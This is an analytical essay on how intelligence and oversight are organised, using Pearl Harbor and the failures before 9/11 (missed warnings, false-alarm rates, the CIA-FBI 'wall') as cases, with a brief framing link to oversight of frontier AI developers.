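# Centralised and decentralised intelligence and oversight: surprise attacks and the governance of advanced AI

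## What centralised and decentralised mean for intelligence and oversight

Governments run intelligence agencies to learn what other states and armed groups are planning, and above all to avoid surprise attack. They can give this work to one organisation or spread it over many, and they tend to reopen the choice after a disaster. The United States did so after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A joint committee of Congress concluded in 1946 that the country needed a unified military command and a better intelligence system, and in July 1947 Congress passed the National Security Act, which created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The agency's short history of its founding, *A Look Back …Creating the CIA*, ties the decision to "the lessons of Pearl Harbor". On 11 September 2001 the jihadist network al-Qaeda surprised the country again, hijacking four airliners,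 destroying the World Trade Center in New York and hitting the Pentagon.

Either the United States had built a central intelligence system that failed, or it had never really built one. Further centralisation looks like a poor remedy if a central system had failed, but if none had existed, nobody had yet tested the idea.

*Central Intelligence* (Warner, 2001), a CIA collection of the charters that governed American intelligence from 1946 onwards, supports the "never built" view. Warner, a historian on the agency's staff, describes the CIA of 1947 as an independent, central agency "but not a controlling one". Admiral David Jeremiah writes more bluntly in his foreword, dated September 2001, that the centralisation implied in the Act never fully happened, mainly because the same Act limited the director's powers. In an essay evidently drafted before the attacks, Warner counted the lack of any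 national intelligence disaster since the Cold War as a reason to leave the structure alone until a crisis showed that it needed repair.

### Who did what before 2001

Intelligence work includes collection, analysis and warning. Collection means gathering information from human sources, intercepted communications (signals intelligence) or satellite pictures (imagery). Analysis turns that information into a judgement, and all-source analysis draws on every kind of collection. Warning means telling someone who can act, early enough to act, that an attack may be coming. Oversight, by contrast, means one body checking on the conduct of another. The overseers of US intelligence agencies include the committees that both houses of Congress made permanent in the 1970s. In AI, oversight most often means people supervising the systems themselves, but it also covers public authorities watching the companies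 that build those systems. The choice between one body and several arises in this second kind of AI oversight.

Warner counted thirteen US intelligence organisations in 2001, eight of them inside the Defense Department. The CIA ran human sources abroad, carried out covert action and wrote all-source analysis for the president. It had no law-enforcement powers, and the Los Angeles Times' *A Fundamental Uncertainty*, drawing on a staff statement from the official inquiry into the attacks, reports that the 1947 Act barred it from internal security. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, handled internal security and pursued terrorists inside the country largely by building criminal cases against them. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department since its creation in 1952, intercepted and analysed foreign communications. The Director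 of Central Intelligence (DCI) ran the CIA and nominally headed all thirteen organisations, which officials collectively call the intelligence community.

The DCI could command only the CIA and a "comparatively tiny" staff for managing the intelligence community, according to Senator Richard Shelby, whom Jacobson quotes in an analysis for the Washington Institute. Most of the money and people belonged to the Defense Department, partly because its agencies managed the expensive collection systems, as *Staff Statement 11* explains. Estimates of the department's share of intelligence spending in this period run from 80 to 85 per cent.

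*How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganising the government in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, lists three powers that any chief executive needs and the director of central intelligence (DCI) lacked: control of the money, the ability to hire and fire senior managers, and the ability to set common standards for staff and information systems. The DCI combined the agencies' budget requests into a single programme for Congress. But once Congress had voted the funds, the money for the CIA, the NSA and the satellite and imagery agencies went to the secretary of defense, who passed the CIA's share to the DCI and paid the others directly. The secretary had to ask for the DCI's agreement before nominating someone to run the NSA, but could send the name to the president without it, and the DCI could not dismiss that person afterwards. The DCI had even less say over the FBI's national security chief,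 whom the attorney general appointed after consulting him.

Successive presidents tried to strengthen the post, and the DCI had some power, though it varied over time. Jimmy Carter's order of 1978 gave the DCI full and exclusive responsibility for approving the national intelligence budget, but Ronald Reagan diluted this in 1981. In 1992 Congress required the agencies to get the DCI's approval before their budgets could enter the national programme, and allowed him to move some funds and staff between projects, within careful limits. This was more formal authority than the Commission credited him with. But the Commission also observed that DCIs often did not use the authority they had. Warner likewise found that, over the Cold War as a whole, DCIs faced cabinet secretaries who saw no reason to yield, so they neglected coordination and ran the CIA instead.

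The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, warned of this problem in 1948, just after representatives of the other agencies refused in a meeting to treat the DCI as more than an equal. In a passage that the CIA reprints in its history of its directors, he wrote that if the DCI could work only by requesting cooperation, "the task is hopeless". People at the CIA had an obvious interest in this complaint, but a senator and an independent commission reached much the same view of the DCI's powers.

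So the United States had a coordinator but no central authority over intelligence. A central authority might still have missed the plot. An essay from the Hoover Institution points to the CIA, the one agency the DCI fully controlled. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, he "declared war" on the group in a memo and wrote that the agency should spare no resources. Congress's inquiry later found that many top CIA officials had not heard of the memo until after September 2001, and that few if any analysts had moved to the new task. One neglected memo is weak evidence about what a DCI with real budget power might have done across the whole intelligence community, but it counts against the view that missing authority alone explains the failure.

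### Four questions inside one word

Some of the confusion arises because people use "central" for several different arrangements. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) distinguishes three of them.

Centralisation in the strict sense means placing the power to decide in one body instead of several. It can involve the level of government, as when a federal law displaces fifty sets of state rules, or the number of bodies at one level, as when two federal agencies merge.

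Several bodies may have the same task, or each may have its own. Camacho and Glicksman say two bodies overlap only if they perform the same function on the same subject. If one agency sets a pollution limit and another issues permits under it, they share a subject but don't overlap, because their functions differ.

Separate bodies can act independently or coordinate, which means adjusting their actions to one another, with or without a common superior. Coordination ranges from announcing decisions already made, through a duty to consult, up to a veto. Bodies can coordinate even when their responsibilities do not overlap. Camacho and Glicksman imagine one agency that controls asbestos from factory smokestacks and another that regulates asbestos in brake linings. The two could agree to keep total human exposure below a shared limit.

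Reformers easily confuse the number of agencies with how much their duties overlap and how well they coordinate. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department because small firms were struggling with duplicated programmes and poor coordination. The proposal addressed the number of agencies, although the complaints were about overlap and coordination. Camacho and Glicksman point out that the new department's four divisions would still have had seemingly overlapping remits, since the small-business and statistics divisions could both claim responsibility for statistics about small businesses. Redrawing the six agencies' duties would have reduced the duplication without a merger. Camacho and Glicksman criticise the intelligence reforms that followed 2001 on similar grounds.

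The dimensions constrain each other at one extreme. A single body has no other body to overlap or coordinate with, although its internal divisions may do both. Elsewhere, the dimensions can move in directions that reformers don't expect. Under floor preemption, for example, a federal law sets a minimum standard and stricter state laws survive. If Congress creates a new federal regulator on these terms, authority becomes more centralised because a federal body now sets the minimum, but overlap also rises because the states still regulate the same thing. A federal law that forbids stricter state rules also centralises authority, but removes the overlap.

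A fourth question is whether information is pooled, meaning that everyone who needs it can read it, regardless of who has the power to act on it. Camacho and Glicksman treat the exchange of information as one of the milder forms of coordination. Separating pooling from coordination is useful for studying surprise attacks, because two agencies can read the same files and still act without regard for each other, or plan an operation together without opening their files to each other.

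The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, is an example of poor pooling. The 9/11 Commission found that the FAA's list of people whom airlines must not carry had 12 names on it on 11 September 2001. A State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had some 60,000. The FAA's list was for direct threats to aviation, so not everyone on the State Department's list belonged on it. But the long-time head of the FAA's civil aviation security division testified that he had not known the State Department's list existed until he heard of it at a public hearing in January 2004. The FAA had access to part of the data but apparently found it too difficult to use, so the access did not amount to useful pooling.

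Four simplified arrangements show how the answers can come apart.

| Arrangement | Authority | Duplication | Coordination | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone agency | One body | None, for want of a second body | None, for the same reason | Depends on its internal rules |
| A coordinator without command | Many bodies | Some | Yes, by request and persuasion | Partial, at each agency's discretion |
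| Rival agencies that share a database | Many bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival agencies that share nothing | Many bodies | Yes | No | No |

The two sets of rival agencies differ only in whether they pool information, so a government could fix that defect without changing who holds authority. The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) was roughly a coordinator without command before 2001. A lone agency's files are not automatically open to its own staff. The Hoover essay complains that even after the "declaration of war", nobody changed the security rules so that other analysts, such as those who tracked financial networks, could contribute what they might have had on al-Qaeda.

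The shared database fairly closely resembles one of the 9/11 Commission's proposals. Each agency would keep its own database, but staff in other agencies could search it. Rules would control access to particular data, and every query would leave an audit trail. No central body would need to own the information. But the Commission thought that no agency could create this system alone, and that only the president could get all of them to accept common standards. Pooling information may therefore require some central authority to set it up, even if little is needed to keep it running.

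The right arrangement may also differ between kinds of work. The Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, which summarises the same framework, argues that an arrangement that suits the funding of a programme can be wrong for enforcement. For intelligence, *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) divides the handling of information into generating, disseminating and analysing it. A government might sensibly leave collection with many agencies, pool the results, and then decide separately whether to have one team of analysts or several.

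### Misses, false alarms and compartments

Someone watching for threats can miss a real one or raise a false alarm when there is none. With a given detector, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. Before 2001, the airport checkpoint guide that the airlines developed with the FAA allowed knives with blades under four inches. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives failed. Screeners could have found small blades only by making the metal detectors much more sensitive, which would have set off many more alarms for innocent passengers and lengthened the queues. The FAA also did not regard such knives as menacing. People who set an alarm threshold have to weigh disruption they see every day against an attack that may never happen, so the decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight.

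Compartmentation is the practice of limiting information to those whom officials judge to need it, in order to protect the source. It works against pooling, but it has a real justification. During the Cold War, the Hoover essay explains, the United States watched the Soviet Union through a small number of highly sensitive systems, and the Soviets could easily take countermeasures once they knew what the Americans were watching. Analysts often followed one target for their whole career, so shutting everyone else out did little harm. The 9/11 Commission objected that a "need to know" rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need the information, and nobody can when the adversary is scattered and changing. As a compromise, it recommended writing each report so that the facts are separate from the source and method, circulating the facts widely, and making readers apply for the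 rest.

The same terms apply to the oversight of advanced AI, though the organisations involved are different. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. An evaluator tests those models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and may be public, like the UK's AI Security Institute, or private, like the American non-profit METR.

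## Why warnings of attack are missed

The congressional committee that reported on Pearl Harbor in 1946 thought somebody should have seen the attack coming. It complained that officials lacked imagination and did not appreciate the significance of intelligence (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*). Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, gave a less comforting explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She asked how a country that could read top-secret Japanese codes, and could usually predict what Japan's diplomats would do, was so unprepared.

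Roberta Wohlstetter argued that officials had plenty of evidence before the attack on Pearl Harbor but could not pick it out from the other information they received. She called evidence of the real threat "signal". "Noise" is everything that competes with it for attention, including accurate reports about other dangers.

### What Washington and Hawaii knew in 1941

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, US codebreakers had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher but could not read the navy's main operational code. Tokyo did not tell its diplomats where the fleet would strike, so their messages could not reveal the target. The messages did contain hints, and more came from radio listening posts, patrols and radar.

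| Signal | Who held it | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| In September, Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate which ships lie in which part of Pearl Harbor | Army and Navy intelligence in Washington, which did not pass it to the commanders in Hawaii | Routine curiosity, since Tokyo asked about ships in other ports too |
| Peace talks collapse in late November | Washington, which warned Hawaii on 27 November | War soon, probably in Southeast Asia |
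| Japan's aircraft carriers go silent on the radio | Navy radio analysts in Hawaii | The carriers are probably in home waters |
| A destroyer attacks a submarine near the harbour entrance, an hour before the raid | The Navy in Hawaii | Possibly one more mistaken sighting |
| Radar shows a large group of aircraft to the north | The Army in Hawaii | American bombers due from California |

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington had the decoded messages and Hawaii had the last-minute sightings, so sharing this information better might have helped. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, argued afterwards that he would have acted differently had he seen Tokyo's questions about his ships. But Hawaii's commanders also coordinated badly. General Walter Short, the Army commander there, prepared against sabotage and assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed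 that the Army's radar was on full watch. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted by the business blog SKMurphy, the economist Thomas Schelling included among the causes of surprise the contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

The evidence also pointed in several directions. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal tribute, mentions intelligence that made Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines look like the target. Earlier signs of an imminent attack had come to nothing, which lowered the Americans' guard. US planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Northridge's CIA historical article, *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, considers how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect an intelligence officer's judgement.

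Some of the noise was accurate information. By late November officials expected a Japanese attack and, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines, but within hours of those attacks it also struck the fleet at Pearl Harbor, a target the officials had missed.

People had imagined an air attack on Pearl Harbor without regarding it as likely on any particular morning, so it is hard to blame the surprise on a simple lack of imagination. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the US fleet had rehearsed such an attack in its annual exercises since 1928. In August 1941, a Honolulu newspaper ran a headline about General Short's fear of an air raid.

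The signals before Pearl Harbor look obvious now because we know which ones mattered. An investigator who knows the target can search the files for Hawaii and ignore everything about Panama, but an analyst in November 1941 had to read both. Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The 9/11 Commission quoted this passage as a warning to itself, and tried to ask whether each clue would have meant anything to people at the time.

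Some missed warnings were not clear only in hindsight. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model of an analyst who revises the odds of attack as evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread. But Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew that this silence was the one that mattered, so their result is stronger evidence that analysts could have read it better than that they should have.

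### Why most alarms are false

Rare events make even a good warning system hard to trust. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in 1,000. The system raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks, but also on 5 per cent of quiet days. On average, 1,000 days look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack days | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Quiet days | 49.95 | 949.05 | 999 |

In every 1,000 days, the system raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and 49.95 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is right is about 1.8 per cent. It catches nine attacks in ten, but it raises about 55 false alarms for each true one because quiet days outnumber attack days by 999 to one.

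Catching every attack would barely help, because only 2 per cent of alarms would be true even then. Cutting false alarms would help more. For half of all alarms to be true, the system could raise a false alarm on only about one quiet day in 1,100.

An alarm is also more credible when the background danger is higher. If talks have collapsed and the daily chance of attack has risen to one in 20, the same alarm is right nearly half the time. Intelligence officers call broad evidence of growing danger strategic warning, and evidence about a particular attack tactical warning. Strategic warning makes tactical warning more credible. In 1941 commanders had strategic warning that war was close, but anyone in Hawaii had to divide that danger among all the places Japan might strike.

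An official who spent two years in the job would receive about 37 of these alarms, with a slightly better than even chance that every one was false. Someone who always ignored them would nearly always be right. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and by his own account he was wrong only twice.

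False alarms also damage the credibility of the people who raise them. Israel's commanders considered an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. According to information Betts received from the historian Michael Handel, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility relative to the intelligence officers because of the May alarm. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues. A correct warning can do similar harm, because an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack, which makes the warning look false.

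Ignoring an alarm that has only a 1.8 per cent chance of being right can still be a serious mistake. A precaution that would prevent all the damage is worth taking if the damage would be more than about 57 times the cost of the precaution. Moving aircraft apart on an airfield may easily meet that condition, but evacuating a city on every alarm would not. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, contrasts warning with the usual analytic habit of saying what is most likely. In the example, the most likely outcome after an alarm is that nothing happens, and an analyst who reports only that gives the decision-maker no reason to take even an inexpensive precaution.

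As at the airport checkpoints, however, officials can see the burden an alert imposes but seldom what it prevents. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* therefore recommends that senior leaders defend subordinates who acted prudently on a warning that did not come true, which it describes as its hardest proposal to carry out.

Pooling intelligence gathers the noise along with the signals, so it does not by itself make a warning easier to find. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the thinking behind the CIA was that analysts with all the data in one place could tune in to the warning as a radio tunes in to a station. But suppose that each of ten agencies holds ten useful reports among 10,000. Together they hold 100 among 100,000, and an analyst who reads 1,000 at random will find one useful report on average, the same as she would at a single agency. Pooling helps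 when she can use a name or date from one file to search the others.

More data can also make alarms less reliable, even as the system catches more attacks. If pooling raised the catch rate in the example from 90 to 95 per cent, but doubled false alarms to 10 per cent of quiet days, the system would miss half as many attacks, but only 0.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Whether the country would be safer depends on whether officials kept responding to alarms. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before the 2001 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of threat warnings.

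### Betts's case that some failures are inevitable

Betts wrote after the Vietnam War and the 1973 surprise attack, when reformers were again proposing to reorganise intelligence. He argued that organisational changes cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because many sources of error are dilemmas that cannot be resolved.

He first argues that the evidence before an attack is ambiguous. There may be too little of it, or too much that conflicts. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, a student essay that sets out the argument clearly, explains that analysts mislead the decision-maker if they smooth over the doubts. But if they report every doubt, the estimate gives little guidance, and the decision-maker can pick the parts that suit an existing policy.

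If a government responds to the ambiguity by always assuming the worst, it has to stay on constant alert, which costs money and wears people out. Officials who treat every threat as serious also become less sensitive to the real one. The 55 false alarms in the example show how quickly that can happen.

A correct estimate can still fail because of the people who receive it. Betts thought that crucial errors were made seldom by collectors of raw information, occasionally by analysts, and "most often by the decision makers", as quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*. Leaders come to office with existing beliefs, have little time to read, and often dismiss correct warnings. Legislation cannot easily fix this, and leaders also need some preconceptions to make sense of ambiguous evidence.

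Finally, remedies create new faults. A Senate committee found that in the 1974 Cyprus crisis, leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Betts points out that the opposite fault largely caused the failure of October 1973, when people disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely. A rule that corrected either fault would have made the other worse. Leaders can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but listeners can discount someone whose job is to disagree, and may then discount sincere dissenters as well. Inviting several agencies to argue their case gives the leader more views, but leaves a non-expert to judge between experts. Reforms also fade, especially if busy officials see no practical benefit from them.

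Betts's conclusion is milder than his article's subtitle, *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, suggests. He accepts that modest reforms may make errors less likely, but denies that any reform can eliminate them. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often failures must happen. A more reliable system is clearly worth having, even though it too will eventually fail. A system that catches 90 per cent of attacks has about a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one in a series of ten. At 99 per cent, the chance falls below 10 per cent.

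### Can organisations do better?

In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) responds to Betts's later remark that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures" by arguing that the US agencies were nowhere near the best before 2001 and could have been better. She blames cultures that resisted new tasks, promotions that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which nobody had the power to match resources to priorities. Governments can at least try to change these things, unlike the ambiguity of the evidence.

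Zegart's reply answers anyone who treats inevitability as an excuse, but it does not show how much an agency can improve. She had hoped to compare how well different agencies adapted to the end of the Cold War, but dropped the idea partly because the officials and experts she asked said that none had done particularly well. Without a successful agency for comparison, it is hard to tell which organisational faults mattered most, or whether fixing them would have been enough. Betts could read the lack of successes as support for his view.

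Erik Dahl, a retired Navy intelligence officer, disputes a more basic assumption shared by Wohlstetter and Zegart, that the government already had important clues. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief that names Zegart among the scholars he opposes, Dahl argues that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not yet been collected. In his theory, prevention requires both precise tactical warning of a particular attack and decision-makers willing to listen to it and act.

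In his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl tests the theory on pairs of failures and successes. The clearest pair, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, is Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Dahl argues that before Pearl Harbor the Americans lacked specific intelligence about the attack, and leaders responded poorly to what they had. By the spring of 1942, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of the Japanese naval code. They suspected that the designator "AF" meant Midway, so they had the base announce in plain language that its water plant had failed. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water. Some Navy analysts in Washington had doubted that Midway was the target, but the fleet's commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, trusted his codebreakers and sent his carriers to wait for the Japanese.

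Precision matters so much partly because reports that give the target and the date seldom appear on a quiet day. If such reports preceded only 30 per cent of attacks but appeared on just one quiet day in 1,000, they would be right about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for the general alarm. Leaders would have good reason to take them more seriously, but a government that waited for them would miss most attacks.

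The main weakness in Dahl's advice is that a leader who insists on precise warning may never get it, or may get it too late. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an Army War College article, argues that the process leading from intelligence collection to decision, even when it works correctly, is not designed to predict specific events. Schelling had made a similar observation about people who cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion.

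It is also unclear how a government can make its leaders receptive to warnings without a disaster. Dahl points out in his brief that the FBI and other agencies foiled a plot to bomb New York landmarks in 1993, months after they had failed to stop the first bombing of the World Trade Center. The FBI had an informant among the plotters. Nobody had reorganised the agencies in between, which supports his claim that structure was not decisive. But by his own account, the first bombing had made officials look harder for similar groups and listen to what they found, just as Pearl Harbor had prepared commanders for Midway. The two conditions may therefore not be independent, since frightened officials also fund better intelligence collection.

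The reviewer finds Dahl's shorter cases cursory, and notes that he treats the 1973 war only from the American side, leaving out how Israeli leaders responded to their own intelligence. A second reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects that military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty, so what persuades them to act may not persuade the officials who handle terrorism. Two years before the book, Dahl (2011) studied a larger set of foiled plots in *The Plots that Failed*, but he concedes there that studying only failed plots cannot show whether successful ones had the same features.

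### What this means for reorganisation

If Wohlstetter is right, pooling intelligence reports in one agency should help only where it also helps people separate the relevant reports from the irrelevant ones. Otherwise a new central agency would face the same mixture in greater volume, and would probably be surprised in the same way.

Betts would expect small gains that fade, followed by failures of a different kind. In 2005 an official commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended more centres that bring together analysts from several agencies. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts replied that such centres reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to information and become large, rigid bureaucracies themselves.

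Reorganisation matters more in Zegart's account than in Dahl's. Her account implies that misses should become less frequent under a new leader who can move money and people, and whose agencies promote staff for working together, but not if reform only adds an office above unchanged agencies. Dahl thinks restructuring at the top matters little in the short run, though he allows that new bodies may help intelligence agencies adapt to terrorism over time. He would focus on local intelligence collection and on trust between intelligence officers and the people they advise.

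Counting attacks before and after a reform will rarely settle the disagreement. If an attack occurs every 1,000 days on average, ten attacks take about 27 years. Over that time, a system that catches 90 per cent of attacks misses an average of 1, and a system that catches 95 per cent misses an average of 0.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. Researchers can learn more from individual cases by tracing who held a report, whom they told and why nobody acted.

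## What US agencies knew before 11 September 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the House and Senate intelligence committees held a Joint Inquiry. The first finding in its *Final Report* (2002) was that none of the intelligence identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. Dahl was therefore right that nobody had collected a precise warning. But the agencies did have information that was clearly relevant, "particularly when considered for its collective significance", and it is harder to say how much they could have done with it.

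### Two men from Kuala Lumpur

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials knew little more about them, but guessed correctly that Khalid and Nawaf might belong to "an operational cadre". In early January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda members meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. CIA officers photographed one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and learned his full name and passport number. They also learned that he had a multiple-entry US visa. Twenty months later he and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who was also at the meeting, helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

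The CIA did not yet know Nawaf's surname, but other agencies could have supplied it. According to the 9/11 Commission, NSA analysts could have worked out from their own database that he might be Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. The State Department could then have found that it had given him a US visa in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. NSA staff did not look because nobody asked them to, though a request from the CIA would have been enough. The law professor Lerner (2005) defends them in *Calling a Truce in the Culture Wars*. A presidential order limited the NSA to collecting, processing and distributing intelligence as the DCI directed, and without some such limit the agency would have far more signals than it could handle.

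On 8 January Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man, known as Khallad, flew to Bangkok. The CIA's request for help reached officials there after the two-hour flight had landed, and the men disappeared into the city. On 12 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing. Two days later he told them that officials were still tracking the men, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

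Nobody at the CIA was in charge of following the men from one country to the next. Each field office covered a territory, and headquarters saw its job as supporting them. The head of the al-Qaeda unit told the Commission that he did not think he was supposed to direct the operation. His superior, Cofer Black, remembered it as interesting but "not heavy water yet". Yet the DCI, the president's national security adviser and the director of the FBI had all received regular updates on it. Zegart cites this against the defence that the warning was lost in noise, as Wohlstetter said of Pearl Harbor. In her view, the CIA had picked out the signal and then lost it. Her argument is persuasive for Kuala Lumpur, but less so for later clues that never reached a senior official.

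The CIA then had three chances to alert the FBI and to put the men on the State Department's watchlist, which could have kept them out of the country. It learned of Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. In March the Bangkok office reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but headquarters either did not notice the cable or did not recognise the name, so the CIA "knew" he was in America only in that its files recorded it. In January 2001 a source identified Khallad as an attendee of the Kuala Lumpur meeting. By then investigators regarded him as a major figure in the bombing of the USS Cole, which had killed 17 American sailors the previous October. Mihdhar was outside the United States at the time of the identification, and a watchlist entry might have stopped him from returning.

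Zegart attributes these lapses to the CIA's lack of formal training or a settled procedure for watchlisting terrorists, which its Cold War work had seldom required it to do. One employee told Congress that it was "not incumbent" even on the unit that tracked Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, to put someone like Mihdhar on the list.

CIA staff also withheld the information from FBI colleagues they met in person. In January 2000 a CIA employee told two FBI employees what Mihdhar had been doing in Malaysia, but did not mention the visa. In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI's international terrorism section reread the old cables and concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but did not tell the FBI staff he worked with. On 11 June a CIA analyst showed Mihdhar's photograph to New York agents who were investigating the Cole bombing. One of them asked why the CIA had been following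 Mihdhar, and the analyst replied that the information could not be passed on yet.

The two men had lived openly in San Diego. They signed a rental agreement in their real names, Hazmi was in the telephone directory, and both had frequent contact with an FBI informant. An FBI agent who handled the informant later told Congress that the CIA's information "would have made a huge difference".

The Commission doubts that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks. Al-Qaeda had coped when the United States refused entry to other members of the plot, and neither man was a pilot. Following the two men might have achieved more. Zegart reports that Hazmi was probably second in command, and that he met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams between May and July 2001. Agents who watched him patiently might have found most of the other hijackers. But they might also have lost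 him, as the CIA had in Bangkok, and officials might have judged that risk too great.

### The late search and the "wall"

The government finally watchlisted Mihdhar and Hazmi on 23 August 2001, nineteen days before the attacks. It did so after two FBI analysts and a CIA analyst went back through the files on their own initiative.

FBI headquarters assigned the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi to its New York field office alone and labelled it "routine", the lowest priority. The office gave it to an agent who had just finished his first year in the bureau and had never led an intelligence investigation. He started with the city's Marriott hotels. Nobody asked the San Diego office about the men, searched bank and credit card records, or gave their names to the FAA for its warnings to airlines. On the night of 11 September another New York agent requested a search of public records and had Mihdhar's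 San Diego address within hours. In August the address would have given agents a useful lead but not an immediate arrest, since Hazmi had already been in Virginia that spring.

The FBI analyst who requested the search thought it urgent enough to telephone New York before finishing the paperwork, which she had never done before. She classed it as an intelligence investigation, although another agent pressed for a criminal one, which would have had more people and a higher priority. On 29 August a New York agent protested to headquarters that "someday someone will die". The dispute was over what officials called the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations.

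The wall was the set of laws, court orders and internal rules that separated the FBI's intelligence investigators, who tried to find out what spies and terrorists were planning, from its criminal investigators, who gathered evidence to convict people of past crimes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed after Congress examined domestic spying in the 1970s, set up a special court to oversee surveillance for intelligence purposes. Officials worried that prosecutors might use this surveillance, or appear to use it, to avoid the protections for criminal suspects.

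In 2002, as Lerner explains, a higher court ruled that the Act required less separation than the special court had imposed. Before then, FBI agents had to obey orders stricter than the Act. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures to keep the two kinds of investigation apart, and Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick wrote that her own procedures "go beyond what is legally required". Royce Lamberth, the judge who oversaw the special court, also ordered the FBI to separate the investigations and document any information that passed between them. When he found that agents had shared more than he allowed, he barred one of them by name from appearing before the court. Some New York agents then put signs on their desks reading "You may not talk to me".

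Many officials came to believe that the rules forbade more than they did. In July 2001 Congress's auditors reported that agents thought they had to keep their investigations separate from one another. The following month the FBI analyst, her supervisor and a bureau lawyer concluded they could not authorise a criminal search for Mihdhar because the tip had come from intelligence. Zegart says they were wrong, and that the real barriers to sharing such information were low.

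Lerner objects that it is unfair to accuse the FBI of exaggerating the wall when judges and the Justice Department kept ordering it to maintain one. He also notes that Gorelick sat on the 9/11 Commission, which excused her memo and blamed the bureau's culture. His objection has some force, because an agent who has seen a colleague lose his career for sharing too much has good reason to stay well inside the rules, and outsiders may later call that caution "culture". Attorney General Janet Reno told the Commission that the problem was agency culture and a lack of understanding, but the procedures came from her own department.

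The wall does not explain why the CIA failed to watchlist the two men in 2000, since sending their names to the State Department did not require a criminal case. Lerner's clearest example of a legal ban on sharing with the CIA is the secrecy of grand juries, which hear evidence before a prosecution. That rule stopped prosecutors from telling the CIA what they had learned, but in this case the CIA had the information and the FBI needed it.

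### Flight students in Phoenix and Minneapolis

In May 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, began reading old files and noticed how many Islamist extremists were enrolling in local flight schools. On 10 July he sent a memo to six officials at headquarters and two agents in New York, warning that bin Laden might be sending students to train in the United States. He discussed ten people the FBI had investigated and suggested that the bureau list the country's flight schools, get to know their staff, seek access to foreign students' visa records, and consult other intelligence agencies.

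Headquarters did almost nothing with the memo. Nobody sent it to the CIA or to the bureau's senior managers, and Portland was the only other field office to receive it, because one of the ten men had a connection there. Williams expected it to go to "the bottom of the pile", since the FBI rewarded agents for closing criminal cases rather than for studying patterns. The bureau's strategic analysis unit had one person covering al-Qaeda. Williams did not know that colleagues had raised similar worries in earlier reports, because the FBI had no convenient way to search its files.

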